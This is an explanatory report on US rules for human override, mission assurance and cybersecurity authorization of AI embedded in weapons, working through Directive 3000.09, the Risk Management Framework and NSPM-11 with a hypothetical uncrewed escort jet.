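# Human override and mission assurance for AI embedded in US weapons and military aircraft

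## What do override, mission assurance and the Risk Management Framework mean for AI inside a weapon?

The US Department of Defense (DoD) is building artificial intelligence into weapons, aircraft and the software that supports them. It has more than 300 AI projects under way, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), a news story about an October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress. GAO surveyed the officials behind ten of these projects, whose tasks include automatically identifying battlefield targets.

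Several sets of rules apply to a weapon with AI inside it. A directive on autonomy sets out what people must be able to control. The Risk Management Framework (RMF) governs cybersecurity. Mission assurance means keeping the functions a mission depends on working despite failure, accident and attack.

In September 2025, Executive Order 14347 gave the Department of Defense the secondary designation "Department of War", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). Recent memoranda therefore use "DoW" where older directives use "DoD", but both refer to the same institution.

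The rules are easier to follow with an example, such as a hypothetical armed jet that has no crew and escorts other aircraft. Its cameras and radar feed an onboard target-recognition model, which gives each object a label, such as "enemy fighter", and a confidence score. The jet's mission computer attaches the label to the object's track and sends both by radio to a supervising pilot in another aircraft.

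### AI on board and AI in a data center

The model in this example aircraft is embedded AI, meaning a trained model that runs on the computers of a weapon or vehicle under tight limits on time, power and communication. *Adaptive AI Risk & Assurance Framework* (Schleifer, 2025) compares embedded AI with AI in the cloud. The framework comes from a defense contractor, was written with the help of AI tools and has no official force, but the engineering differences it lists are real.

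The first concern is timing, because a one-second delay that would only annoy a chatbot's user can be dangerous in a weapon. If the escort jet and an approaching fighter close on each other at a combined 600 meters per second, they get 300 meters closer during a half-second delay. Security software has to meet the same deadlines, since a scan that delays the recognition model at the wrong moment is itself harmful.

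The jet also has only the processors, memory and electrical power that fit inside it. A data center can run a second model to check the first, log everything and add servers when demand rises. Schleifer points out that the shortage of computing power on board limits monitoring and defenses against attack as well as the model itself.

Someone who wants to corrupt a cloud model usually needs access to its network, accounts or training data. An enemy facing the jet can also attack the model through the jet's sensors, without breaking into a computer, by jamming the radar, sending false GPS signals or showing the camera something that the model mistakes for something else. The enemy may also capture the jet with the model inside.

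Engineers can replace a faulty cloud model within hours. An aircraft that operates in isolation is less exposed to network attack, but its maintainers need a secure way to update it offline, and it may fly with a known fault for some time before they fix it. They may also not hear of a fault at all. KJZZ reported that three of the ten officials in the GAO survey did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

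An enemy can also jam the radio link. For a supervised weapon, this matters more than ordinary loss of service because the link carries the pilot's commands to stop.

### Four acts under one word

Human override is a person's ability to stop, change or take over what an automated function is doing. Schleifer lists it with RMF overlays and mission assurance as a special concern of embedded AI, but writes only one sentence about it, asking for a "reliable human override capability" in case the AI malfunctions or an attacker compromises it. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, uses the verb "override" in its definition of an autonomous weapon but has no glossary entry for it. In practice the word covers at least four acts. This division is unofficial, but it matters because the acts need different equipment and fail in different ways.

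The pilot can refuse approval. The jet reports a target and waits for the pilot's approval before firing. This is technically the simplest override because silence has the same effect as a refusal, so the jet does not fire if an enemy jams the link. But it exists only where the designers made approval a condition of firing.

Aborting an action under way is harder. Once the jet has begun an attack or launched a missile, the pilot has to notice the mistake, decide to abort, and get a command through before impact. Silence now lets the attack continue. After launch, the pilot can abort only if the missile can receive the command, and it may have no receiver.

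Taking manual control means flying the jet or aiming its weapon directly. This requires a steady two-way link with little delay and a pilot who already understands what is happening around the jet. A pilot busy flying another aircraft may not have the free hands or attention to do it.

The pilot can also switch a function off. Disabling target recognition prevents its use in later attacks as well as the current one, while the jet keeps flying and navigating. This works only if the designers have separated the functions well enough. Nobody can safely switch off the software that keeps the jet in the air unless something else takes over.

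A manufacturer could truthfully advertise "human override" for a weapon that offers only one of the four. Some automatic safeguards also resemble an override. In run-time assurance, for example, a simpler, verified monitor replaces a complex controller's unsafe commands without human involvement.

More familiar terms describe the person's place in relation to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting. In the loop, the system acts only after a person approves; on the loop, it acts unless a supervising person intervenes; out of the loop, it acts without human approval or supervision. The Congressional Research Service matches these terms to the directive's categories. "In the loop" corresponds to semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected, "on the loop" to operator-supervised autonomous weapons, and "out of the loop" to what people often call full autonomy.

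DoD policy classifies a weapon as autonomous or semi-autonomous by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target, which is a poor guide to which overrides remain afterwards. An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A weapon that meets this definition still counts as autonomous if it has a supervisor and an abort button. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, even if nobody can call it back after launch.

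The Department of Defense also interprets target selection narrowly. If the pilot designates a particular flight of enemy aircraft, the jet may attack that flight and still count as semi-autonomous. If the pilot tells it to attack any aircraft of a certain model, the department does not regard this as selecting a specific target group, and the jet chooses which individual aircraft to attack.

The degree of human control over a weapon can also change. Suppose the pilot is on the loop, able to intervene, and an enemy jams the jet's radio. The pilot is then out of the loop until the jamming ends, unless the jet's lost-link behavior (what its designers programmed it to do when contact ends) prevents it from firing.

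Governments have no agreed international definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. In the American debate, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes the lack of agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap, but he favors updating the existing definitions.

### Security and the mission

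DoD uses the Risk Management Framework (RMF) to select, assess and monitor a system's security controls and to authorize the system's use. The department's *Risk Management Framework for DoD Systems* (2022) applies the RMF to all of its systems and technologies, however it bought them, and allows a system to operate only with a current authorization. The *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (2025) from CSIAC, one of the department's information centers, still listed that instruction in November 2025.

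A control is a numbered security requirement in SP 800-53, a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains. SI-7, for example, concerns software integrity, meaning whether anyone has altered the software. Engineers can allocate controls to machine, physical or human elements of a system, so a control need not be code, according to the Defense Acquisition University (DAU) page *Cybersecurity and Risk Management Framework*.

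An overlay is a prepared set of additions and changes to the standard controls for one kind of system or technology, such as AI, so that each program doesn't have to work out alone what is needed. Tailoring is the further step of adjusting the selected controls to an individual system and recording the reasons. The main aid for AI is the Department of Defense's *DoD Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (2025). MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* shows that a software instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 still relies on the guide.

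Mission assurance covers more than computers. NIST's glossary entry *mission assurance*, which goes back to a DoD directive, defines it as the work of keeping everything that essential functions depend on running and able to withstand disruption, "in any operating environment or condition". That includes people, fuel, buildings, networks and supply chains. The U.S. Air Force's *AFI10-2400* (2026) is narrower and covers only assets that the department has formally designated as critical. Under that definition, the escort jet's home base might qualify while the jet itself does not.

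### Three questions for one aircraft

Before the jet goes to war, the rules put three questions to it, and different people answer them.

If the jet can select and engage targets by itself, and its intended use falls outside a few exempt classes, two under secretaries of defense and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. One of the under secretaries is different for the second approval. If a pilot is to select every target, the jet counts as semi-autonomous and goes through the ordinary acquisition approvals.

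An authorizing official decides whether a system is secure enough to operate, by either accepting the remaining security risk or refusing to. The Department of Defense requires one for every system, and the post must go to government personnel, not contractors, with relevant expertise in the technology.

Responsibility is least clear for ensuring that the mission survives if the AI fails. Under the Department of Defense's *Mission Assurance* (2016), the head of each military department or agency appoints a senior executive, general or admiral to lead mission assurance. But under the same directive, the acquisition and reliability of weapons "may fall outside the scope" of mission assurance, although they still require coordination with related programs. The program office that buys the jet would therefore probably look after the aircraft's own reliability, while the mission assurance lead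 would look after the bases, networks and supplies it depends on.

Real weapons need further approvals. In 2026 the department ordered faster decisions on weapons against drones. Its press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists four sources of delay: authority to operate, radio spectrum, weapons safety and legal review. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later issued a corrected copy of counter-drone guidance, apparently the memorandum that gave this order, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Even if the memorandum speeds up decisions, approval in one of the four areas does not replace approval in another.

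For example, suppose that the jet's model labels a civil airliner as an enemy bomber. The pilot is on the loop but does not react in time to stop the jet from firing. Under DoD policy, this is an unintended engagement, the use of force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target. Preventing such engagements is the main purpose of the weapons directive.

The jet may still have rightly passed its security assessment. Nobody broke in, and the model on board is the one the program approved, so an integrity check under SI-7 finds nothing wrong. The Department of Defense's tailoring guide leaves out expectations about AI performance and refers readers elsewhere for them. The authorizing official may look at test results that reveal the weakness, but the security controls do not measure how often the model confuses airliners with bombers.

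If the same model were in a jet that waits for approval, the pilot could look at the image, see an airliner and refuse. The escort would continue without an unintended engagement, even though the model had made the same error. The outcome would be better because the pilot had the time and information to catch the error, which is not guaranteed.

The model can also make the opposite mistake and label an enemy fighter as an airliner. The jet then harms no one by mistake and its software is intact, but the aircraft it was escorting loses its protection. That protection can also be lost if the pilot switches target recognition off after one false alarm and has no other sensor or aircraft to fall back on. This override prevents a wrongful attack but harms the mission. The Department of Defense anticipated this tradeoff in its weapons directive. Under the directive, minimizing failure means reducing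 unintended engagements to acceptable levels "while meeting mission objectives", so a weapon that never fires does not satisfy it.

The pilot sees the same wrong label whatever caused it, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the model had too few airliners in its training data, the people who train and test it need to fix the problem. If an enemy decoy caused the mistake, it is also a security problem. The tailoring guide draws on MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems, to help programs prepare for such deception.

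## What must a person be able to do under US policy on autonomous weapons?

US policy on autonomous weapons rests on Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which the Department of Defense first issued in November 2012 and reissued on 25 January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days, by 3 September.

The 2023 version of the directive is the latest one known, and programs have worked under it for almost four years. No newer version has come to light in news coverage up to 2 December 2026. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published that day, describes the Pentagon's latest plans for autonomous weapons and does not mention an update, though that is weak evidence either way. Readers can check whether the wording has changed on the Directives Division website,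 where the department publishes its directives.

The revised directive changed little of the 2012 policy. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters that it contained "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to the trade publication Breaking Defense. He attributed the timing to a rule that the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. Human Rights Watch (2023), a critic of the directive, also found no radical change. However, Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Seeks to Facilitate Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, thought the revision was meant to ease autonomous weapons into the arsenal.

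In 2012 the department defined an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention by a "human operator", as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time. The 2023 definition drops the word "human", but the glossary describes an operator as a person, so the change did not open the role to software.

### Which systems the directive covers

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, lethal or not, including armed aircraft and guided missiles that can select targets automatically. It does not cover cyber capabilities, mines, unguided munitions, munitions an operator steers by hand, or unarmed platforms. Horowitz added that it also excludes science and technology work. If the escort jet carried cameras and no weapons, the directive would not cover it, even with the same recognition model on board.

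The directive also does not cover systems that are not weapons. This probably excludes most decision-support systems, which recommend targets or actions to people but do not release weapons themselves. If the recognition model ran in a ground station and sent the pilot a list of recommended targets, the directive would govern the jet that fires but arguably not the model, even though the pilot might depend on it just as heavily.

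*Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues for closing this gap. It proposes that the definition of an autonomous weapon include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike.

### Three classes of weapon

A weapon may do much by itself and still count as semi-autonomous. Once the pilot selects a flight of four enemy fighters, the jet may track them, rank them, choose when to fire and guide its missile to the target. A person "in the loop" in this sense might therefore have made the decision several minutes before the shot and might not know exactly when it will come.

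The Department of Defense classifies "fire and forget" missiles as semi-autonomous if crews follow tactics that maximize the chance that the missile's seeker will find only the selected targets when it switches on. Crews exercise control by choosing how and when to fire.

An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets its operator step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". An abort button alone does not meet this definition. If the pilot needs eight seconds to understand the display and press the button, but the missile reaches an airliner in five, the pilot cannot prevent the strike.

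The operator must have this ability even when the weapon fails, and the department's definition of failure includes jamming and degraded communications. This requirement is hard to meet for any weapon that a person supervises by radio, because jamming can cut the link. The jet might still qualify if its lost-link behavior stopped it from attacking, although the jet would then be ending the engagement, not the pilot. The 2023 text has no separate rule on what an armed drone must do when it loses contact.

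### Human judgment without approval of every attack

The 2023 directive does not require a person to approve each attack. It does not contain the words "in the loop", and an autonomous weapon is by definition able to attack without a further decision by an operator. The department restricts such weapons through design rules and approvals but has not banned them. Horowitz confirmed to reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

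US policy requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy's glossary does not define this phrase. Because the requirement includes commanders, and because the officials who review a weapon consider how people will plan its use, the judgment can come well before the weapon fires.

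For example, a commander might send the jet to patrol a stretch of sea, check that no civil flights will cross it, and permit attacks on one model of enemy fighter for 20 minutes. The commander has judged where, when and against what the jet may use force, but nobody looks at each target. It is unclear from the text whether that is enough. For most autonomous weapons, three senior officials decide this case by case.

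A ship's gun that shoots down missiles seconds before impact leaves no time to approve each shot, while an attack on a parked vehicle may leave several minutes. A flexible standard can cover both cases, whereas a fixed rule would suit at least one of them badly. But the standard has no stated minimum, so an engineer cannot learn from it what the pilot must know or do before the jet fires, and a critic would struggle to prove that an approved weapon falls short of it. Human Rights Watch called the directive "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal, accountability and security risks of autonomous weapons.

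The policy sets duties for the people who use these weapons as well as for those who design them. Those who authorize, direct or operate the weapons must do so with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. The military departments must certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. Commanders must also use a weapon in line with how it was designed, tested and approved. If senior officials approved the jet for patrols over open sea, a commander who sent it into crowded civil airspace could breach the policy even if the jet worked perfectly.

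### Limits of time and place

The department also requires enough testing and training to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intend. A weapon that cannot do this must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing.

Suppose the commander's permission for the jet to attack ends at 14:20. At 14:19 an enemy fighter comes within range, but the missile would take 90 seconds to reach it, hitting at 14:20:30. The jet has to hold its fire or ask the pilot for more time. If an enemy is jamming the radio, it can only hold its fire. The mission computer must therefore count the missile's flight time against the limit, especially if nobody can call the missile back after launch.

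This rule is valuable because it can work without the pilot noticing anything wrong, but it depends on limits that somebody set in advance and that the jet can measure. If the model labels an airliner as a bomber inside the patrol area at 14:05, the jet's computer detects no breach of its time or area limits. A program could add further limits, such as a minimum confidence score or a ban on attacking aircraft on civil air routes. The department's wording allows these limits but does not require them.

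### Displays and switches

The pilot can intervene in other cases only if the jet shows what it is doing. The Department of Defense directive requires the interface of an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to be easy for trained operators to understand, for instance by clearly showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. The interface must also give feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for turning its functions on and off.

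On the pilot's display, this could mean a marker that distinguishes "waiting for your selection" from "about to attack", a warning when the radio link weakens, and a known sequence of steps for turning off target recognition. The department sets no limit on the number of steps or seconds. A procedure that takes three menus could be clear to a trained pilot but too slow during an attack.

Of the four kinds of override, the directive requires only one, switching off a function, for every weapon it covers. An operator-supervised weapon must by definition let its operator abort an engagement, but a semi-autonomous missile need not allow this after launch. A pilot who selects the targets can refuse approval, but may have no say over the moment of firing. The directive does not require that anyone be able to take manual control.

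### The senior review

Three officials must approve a non-exempt autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering in the first review and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment in the second.

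In the largest programs, formal development starts at an acquisition decision called Milestone B. In others, it starts after the preliminary design review that ends the technology maturation phase. Fielding means making the weapon available for operational use, so a prototype that the department sends on real missions also counts as fielded.

Before development, the officials examine the design and the plans for it. They verify that:

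- commanders and operators will be able to exercise appropriate judgment;
- the weapon will end an engagement or seek input when it cannot stay within its limits;
- the design and the way forces will use it account for risks to people and objects that are not targets;
- the design reduces failures and protects against tampering and cyberattack;
- the program has plans for realistic testing and for following the department's ethical principles for AI;
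- lawyers have completed a preliminary legal review.

Before fielding, the program must have demonstrated, rather than just promised in the design, that the interface, training and tactics allow people to exercise judgment. The officials also check the procedures for activating and deactivating functions, the test results, the final legal review and the arrangements for monitoring the weapon in use. Only the earlier review lists the rule on ending an engagement or seeking input by name, but the general policy still requires confidence, from testing and training, that the weapon will comply with it.

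An approved weapon goes back through both reviews if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the original approval no longer covers them. It is hard to say how much a trained model can change before that happens. If engineers retrained the jet's model on 500 new images of a known decoy, few people would call the result a different weapon. But if they trained it to recognize trucks so that the jet could attack ground convoys, the targets and the mission would both be new.

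Before fielding a weapon, a program must also show that it can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to fix unintended behavior. The directive sets no threshold, such as a percentage change in error rate, for when a fix makes the system a new weapon. A working group of policy, acquisition, research, legal, AI, testing and Joint Staff representatives can advise a program on whether it needs a review.

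### Which uses of the escort jet are exempt?

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Three kinds of autonomous weapon are also exempt.

Operator-supervised weapons may defend staffed bases and crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against urgent or massed attacks. They may also defend deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles. In both cases, they may select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. The remaining exemption covers autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as a microwave beam that stalls an engine. These weapons do not need a supervisor.

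The jet's status therefore depends on how the department intends to use it:

| Intended use | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot selects every target, and the jet has no other mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The pilot can switch on a mode in which the jet selects enemy fighters to hunt | Autonomous in that mode | Yes |
| Under supervision, the jet shoots down missiles heading for the pilot's aircraft | Operator-supervised | Probably not |
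| Under supervision, the jet shoots down missiles heading for itself | Operator-supervised | Probably not |
| Under supervision, the jet flies ahead to find and attack enemy fighters | Operator-supervised | Yes |
| The jet goes on selecting and attacking targets after losing its link | Autonomous, without supervision | Yes |

The jet can probably defend the pilot's aircraft without a senior review because the exemption includes "networked defense", in which the weapon does not have to be on the aircraft it protects. Flying ahead to hunt fighters is harder to describe as local defense against an urgent attack.

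The boundary is less clear when the jet protects other drones. The exemption for defending people is limited to local defense against "time-critical or saturation attacks", but the exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles has no such limit. A program office could therefore argue that a jet escorting an uncrewed tanker may select and attack approaching fighters, under supervision, without a senior review. The argument would depend partly on whether a crewed fighter counts as materiel. The directive itself does not address crewed aircraft, and it refers readers to the department's dictionary for the meaning of "materiel".

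An exemption removes only the requirement for senior review. The jet would still need testing, a legal review, a suitable interface and a design that allows human judgment. Acquisition rules should also require the program to record why it considers the weapon exempt, once before development and again before fielding. A commander may not later turn a missile-defense mode into an offensive one without the senior approval the new use requires.

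### The waiver for urgent need

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review in a case of "urgent military need" if any of the under secretaries involved, or the Vice Chairman, asks for a waiver. A military service that wants the jet quickly therefore has to persuade one of these officials to request one.

The waiver covers the approvals and the checklists that go with them. The rest of the directive still applies, so the jet would still have to allow appropriate human judgment, end engagements that exceed its limits, and undergo testing and legal review. But senior officials outside the program would no longer have to verify all this before the jet goes into development or into service.

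The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require the missed review to be held later. A Deputy Secretary can decide case by case whether to attach such conditions.

### Does the "governable" principle still apply?

In February 2020 the Secretary of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The governable principle, which bears most directly on override, requires the department to design AI that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to be able to "disengage or deactivate" deployed systems that show unintended behavior.

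If the jet's model began to label airliners as bombers, the department would have to be able to take the model out of use. The principle does not specify whether the pilot, a maintenance crew or an automatic monitor should do this, or how quickly. It covers systems that already show unintended behavior, whereas the interface rule gives trained operators a way to deactivate functions for any reason.

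The Department of Defense included all five principles in the 2023 directive and requires AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. The governable principle therefore applies to these weapons as long as the 2023 text is in force, even if the 2020 memorandum is changed or withdrawn. The directive does not extend this requirement to decision-support software outside its scope.

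Programs do not always follow related guidance closely. In 2021 the department issued six tenets for responsible AI, which are based on its earlier ethical principles and include real-time monitoring. KJZZ reported that Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's October 2026 review, said the tenets are in a memo, not a department instruction. Four of the ten officials in the survey said their projects' requirements did not align with the tenets.

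The office that helps teach programs about the guidelines was also short of staff. It had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of the posts by February 2026, and GAO's report described further hiring as unlikely. Few people are therefore available to help programs apply a principle that remains official policy, though these findings do not show that any of the ten projects lacked an off switch.

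### The order to rewrite the directive

The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), formally National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), set the September deadline. It also requires a review of the directive every year after the update, to keep pace with AI. The reissue rule that Horowitz described allowed ten years between versions.

NSPM-11 does not specify how much control a person must have over an attack. It directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which could mean fewer or faster reviews. It also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and its rule on suppliers is meant to keep companies from disabling AI that forces depend on. The White House defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action "as needed". An abort button would fit this definition,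 but so might an automatic monitor or a software correction after the mission.

The updated directive must also ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". This requirement is more about who may give orders than about when a person must be able to step in. A jet that attacked only what its commander had authorized could respect the chain of command without a pilot watching each attack. The updated directive could therefore keep the 2023 rules on human judgment almost word for word, or loosen them considerably, and still comply with the President's order.

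This latitude worried Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) warned that an update that weakened safeguards or disrupted reviews could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that after a serious accident, a host government might withdraw the access to bases and airspace that American forces depend on. An adversary could therefore have a reason to trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing such an accident.

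The technical part of this argument is plausible, since the 2023 directive lists spoofing and decoys among the causes of failure. An enemy that learned to make the escort jet's model misidentify an allied transport as a bomber could do political damage without firing a shot. But Gallego gave no example of an adversary attempting this, and asked whether the department had assessed the possibility. A 90-day deadline for rewriting a policy does not by itself shorten the testing of any weapon. The danger he described depends on which reviews and tests the new policy removes.

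Gallego asked Hegseth to answer six questions by 26 June. They covered friendly fire, enemy manipulation, the protection of local civilians, briefings for allies, and staff to prevent and respond to civilian harm. His question about friendly fire included targeting recommendations from decision-support systems, which made it broader than the existing directive.

The department's plans for a new command are another reason to revise the text. Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, and Vincent reported that a memorandum of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target date for its first operational capability. Planners want the command to have some of the powers of a military service, and they are to discuss acquisition authority with Congress.

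Under the 2023 text of the directive, the military departments, Special Operations Command and the defense agencies must design weapons to allow for human judgment and submit them for senior review. Other combatant commanders are mainly responsible for how weapons are used. The directive's general policy would apply to the new command, but if the command started buying its own weapons, someone would have to decide whether it also had a developer's duties.

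Congress could write its own rules into law, which the department could not then revise alone. A Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Congress usually enacts such rules through the annual defense authorization bill. But the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) shows that the House and Senate had not agreed on a final bill by 17 November. If they do not enact one before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the next Congress has to start again.

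## How does a weapon with AI on board get its security authorization?

The escort jet must have an authorization to operate (ATO) from its authorizing official before it enters service, in addition to any approval it needs under the weapons directive. The Department of Defense describes the process in its 2022 instruction on the Risk Management Framework (RMF), which follows the seven steps in NIST SP 800-37.

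The program should start these steps when it first defines what the jet must do. If it starts late, it still has to complete them all, even if the jet is already flying.

| Step | Who mainly acts | What results |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Senior officials, mission owner, system owner, authorizing official | Assigned roles, a risk assessment, the system's boundary and its registration |
| Categorize | System owner and information owners | Security ratings, recorded in the security plan |
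| Select | System owner | A security plan listing the tailored controls, and a monitoring strategy |
| Implement | System owner | Working controls and an updated security plan |
| Assess | Control assessor | An assessment report, and a plan for fixing the weaknesses it identifies |
| Authorize | Authorizing official | A decision document |
| Monitor | Program manager, system owner, assessor, authorizing official | Regular security reports and an updated set of documents |

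The system owner looks after the jet's security in daily use, including software patches and user accounts. The program manager, who runs the purchase, appoints a security manager and makes sure the RMF work keeps pace with the rest of the program. The authorizing official approves the ratings and the security plan along the way, chooses the assessor, and decides how independent the assessor must be.

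The department prefers authorizing officials to come from the senior leadership of the organization that carries out the mission, not just from its information office. An official responsible for both the mission and security can weigh a security weakness against the harm of grounding a jet.

### Where the system ends

During preparation, the authorizing official sets the authorization boundary, which determines what the jet's security documents must cover. This choice affects the override. If the boundary includes the jet but not the pilot's aircraft, the abort command starts outside the boundary, at a switch in the pilot's cockpit, and travels by radio to the jet's mission computer.

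The Department of Defense's AI tailoring guide tells programs to assess such outside connections and cover them with a security agreement. The agreement for the jet could specify who protects the abort command at each point. But if the two aircraft have different authorizing officials, each official might examine only half of the override.

### Rating the model and the abort link

The rating method comes from the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), an interagency body that sets security rules for military and intelligence systems. Its *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) gives each system separate ratings for confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it, integrity means protecting it from unauthorized changes, and availability means having it when someone needs it.

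Each rating is low, moderate or high, depending on how much harm a loss would cause. The owners of the information rate each type that the system handles. The system then takes the highest rating in each column. For the escort jet, the ratings might look like this:

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The targeting model and its labels | Moderate | High | Moderate |
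| Abort commands on the radio link | Low | High | High |
| The jet as a whole | Moderate | High | High |

These values are illustrative. The model gets a high integrity rating because an enemy who altered it could make the jet treat airliners as bombers. Its availability rating is moderate, assuming the jet holds its fire when it has no labels and the pilot can identify targets another way. If the escorted aircraft had no other protection, the availability rating should be high.

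Secrecy matters least for the abort link. An enemy who reads an abort command learns that the jet is breaking off an attack, which would soon be obvious anyway. Forging the command would help the enemy much more, because it could stop the jet from defending the aircraft it escorts. Blocking or delaying a real command could let a missile hit an airliner.

Integrity and availability matter most in a weapon because a false or missing command can cause irreversible physical harm within seconds. A leaked secret usually does its damage later, when there may be time to respond. A high availability rating brings in stronger controls, such as those on backup communications, but it cannot prevent jamming, so the designers still have to decide what the jet does when it loses contact.

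The Department of Defense's AI guide instead describes confidentiality and integrity as often the main objectives for AI systems. It covers every kind of AI the department uses, including systems whose main risk may be the exposure of sensitive training data, and it lets the exact ratings depend on the mission. Even for a weapon, a program might reasonably rate confidentiality high for the jet's model, because an enemy with a stolen copy could test thousands of decoys against it in private. The case for ranking confidentiality last is much stronger for the abort link than for the model.

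CNSS keeps the three ratings separate to reduce the work of adjusting controls later. Under the rule for other federal systems, the highest of the three determines the whole baseline, so the jet would be "high" for everything. It would then start with the strictest secrecy controls as well, and engineers would have to justify removing any that its small computers couldn't spare the power to run.

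A program that wants to avoid expensive controls has to record the true rating and then argue for changes to the controls. It may not lower the rating.

### How an overlay changes the controls

The ratings determine the baseline, which is the standard set of controls the program starts from. CNSS designed its baselines for a typical system, which has several users, is connected to a network, does general-purpose work and stores information for a long time. It expects few systems to fit this description completely, and a combat aircraft fits it less well than an office network does.

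CNSS describes overlays as "bulk tailoring" by subject matter experts. Each one includes questions that a program answers to determine whether the overlay applies. If the jet processes classified information, for example, the program applies the overlay for classified systems. Other overlays cover spacecraft, intelligence information and connections between networks with different security levels.

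An overlay can add, remove or extend a control, or set a value in it, such as a time limit. These changes can make the controls stricter or more lenient than the baseline, according to CNSS's *Security Control Overlays Template* (2012).

Suppose the baseline requires displays to lock after 15 minutes without input, which protects unattended office computers. A pilot may have touched nothing for 20 minutes when the jet attacks an airliner, and typing a password before intervening could take longer than the missile's flight. An overlay for aircraft could remove the lock during flight and rely on guards and locked cockpits on the ground as a substitute, which is called a compensating control.

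If two overlays conflict, for example because one requires the lock and the other removes it, the authorizing official resolves the conflict with the system owner, the information owner and the officials who oversee risk across the organization. The program then tailors the result to its aircraft.

Some controls must stay because a law, regulation or policy requires them. One policy relevant to the escort jet is CNSSP-28, which covers the cybersecurity of uncrewed national security systems. CSIAC's *Changelog for the DoD Cybersecurity Policy Chart* describes the March 2025 version as setting minimum criteria for defending existing and planned systems against hostile electronic means.

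### What happens when the jet cannot meet a control

A program may drop a control if the risk it addresses does not exist, but CNSS does not allow it to drop one for lack of money or equipment. In that case, the control still applies, and officials have to know that the system does not meet it.

Suppose the security plan calls for a full integrity check of the model, under SI-7, whenever the mission computer starts. The check takes four minutes, but the jet must be ready for takeoff in two. Engineers could instead check the model when maintainers load it, then lock the storage so nobody can alter the model afterwards. The system owner records the change and the reason in the security plan, which goes to the authorizing official for approval.

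If the storage lock will not be ready for another year, the jet has an open weakness. The system owner still records the deviation in the security plan, but must also enter it in a plan of action and milestones (POA&M), which lists known weaknesses and how the program will fix them. In the entry, the owner might explain that someone could alter the model between loading and takeoff, name the engineer responsible for the new storage unit, and set a delivery date. The owner might also require two maintainers to stay with the jet until then.

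The entry lets the authorizing official see the weakness before making a decision and track whether the program meets its repair date, but it does not make the model any safer. If delaying a repair would significantly affect the jet's chances of surviving in combat, the program has to coordinate the delay with the authorizing official, the sponsors of the jet's requirements and the department's cyber forces.

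### How the model joins the jet's package

The escort jet needs an ATO, but its model does not. The department treats a model as a component of the system that hosts it, in this case the jet and its mission computer. The host goes through all seven steps, while the model takes a shorter route called "Assess and Incorporate", which the AI guide describes:

1. The model's developers and cybersecurity staff identify its security requirements and tailor the controls to it.
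2. They assess the model and its training data, looking for tampering, flaws in the code and risks from suppliers.
3. They collect the evidence, including where the model came from, how its developers trained it, which software components it contains, and the results of scans and tests.
4. The system owner adds this evidence to the jet's authorization package. A control assessor reviews the package, and the authorizing official decides on the jet as a whole.

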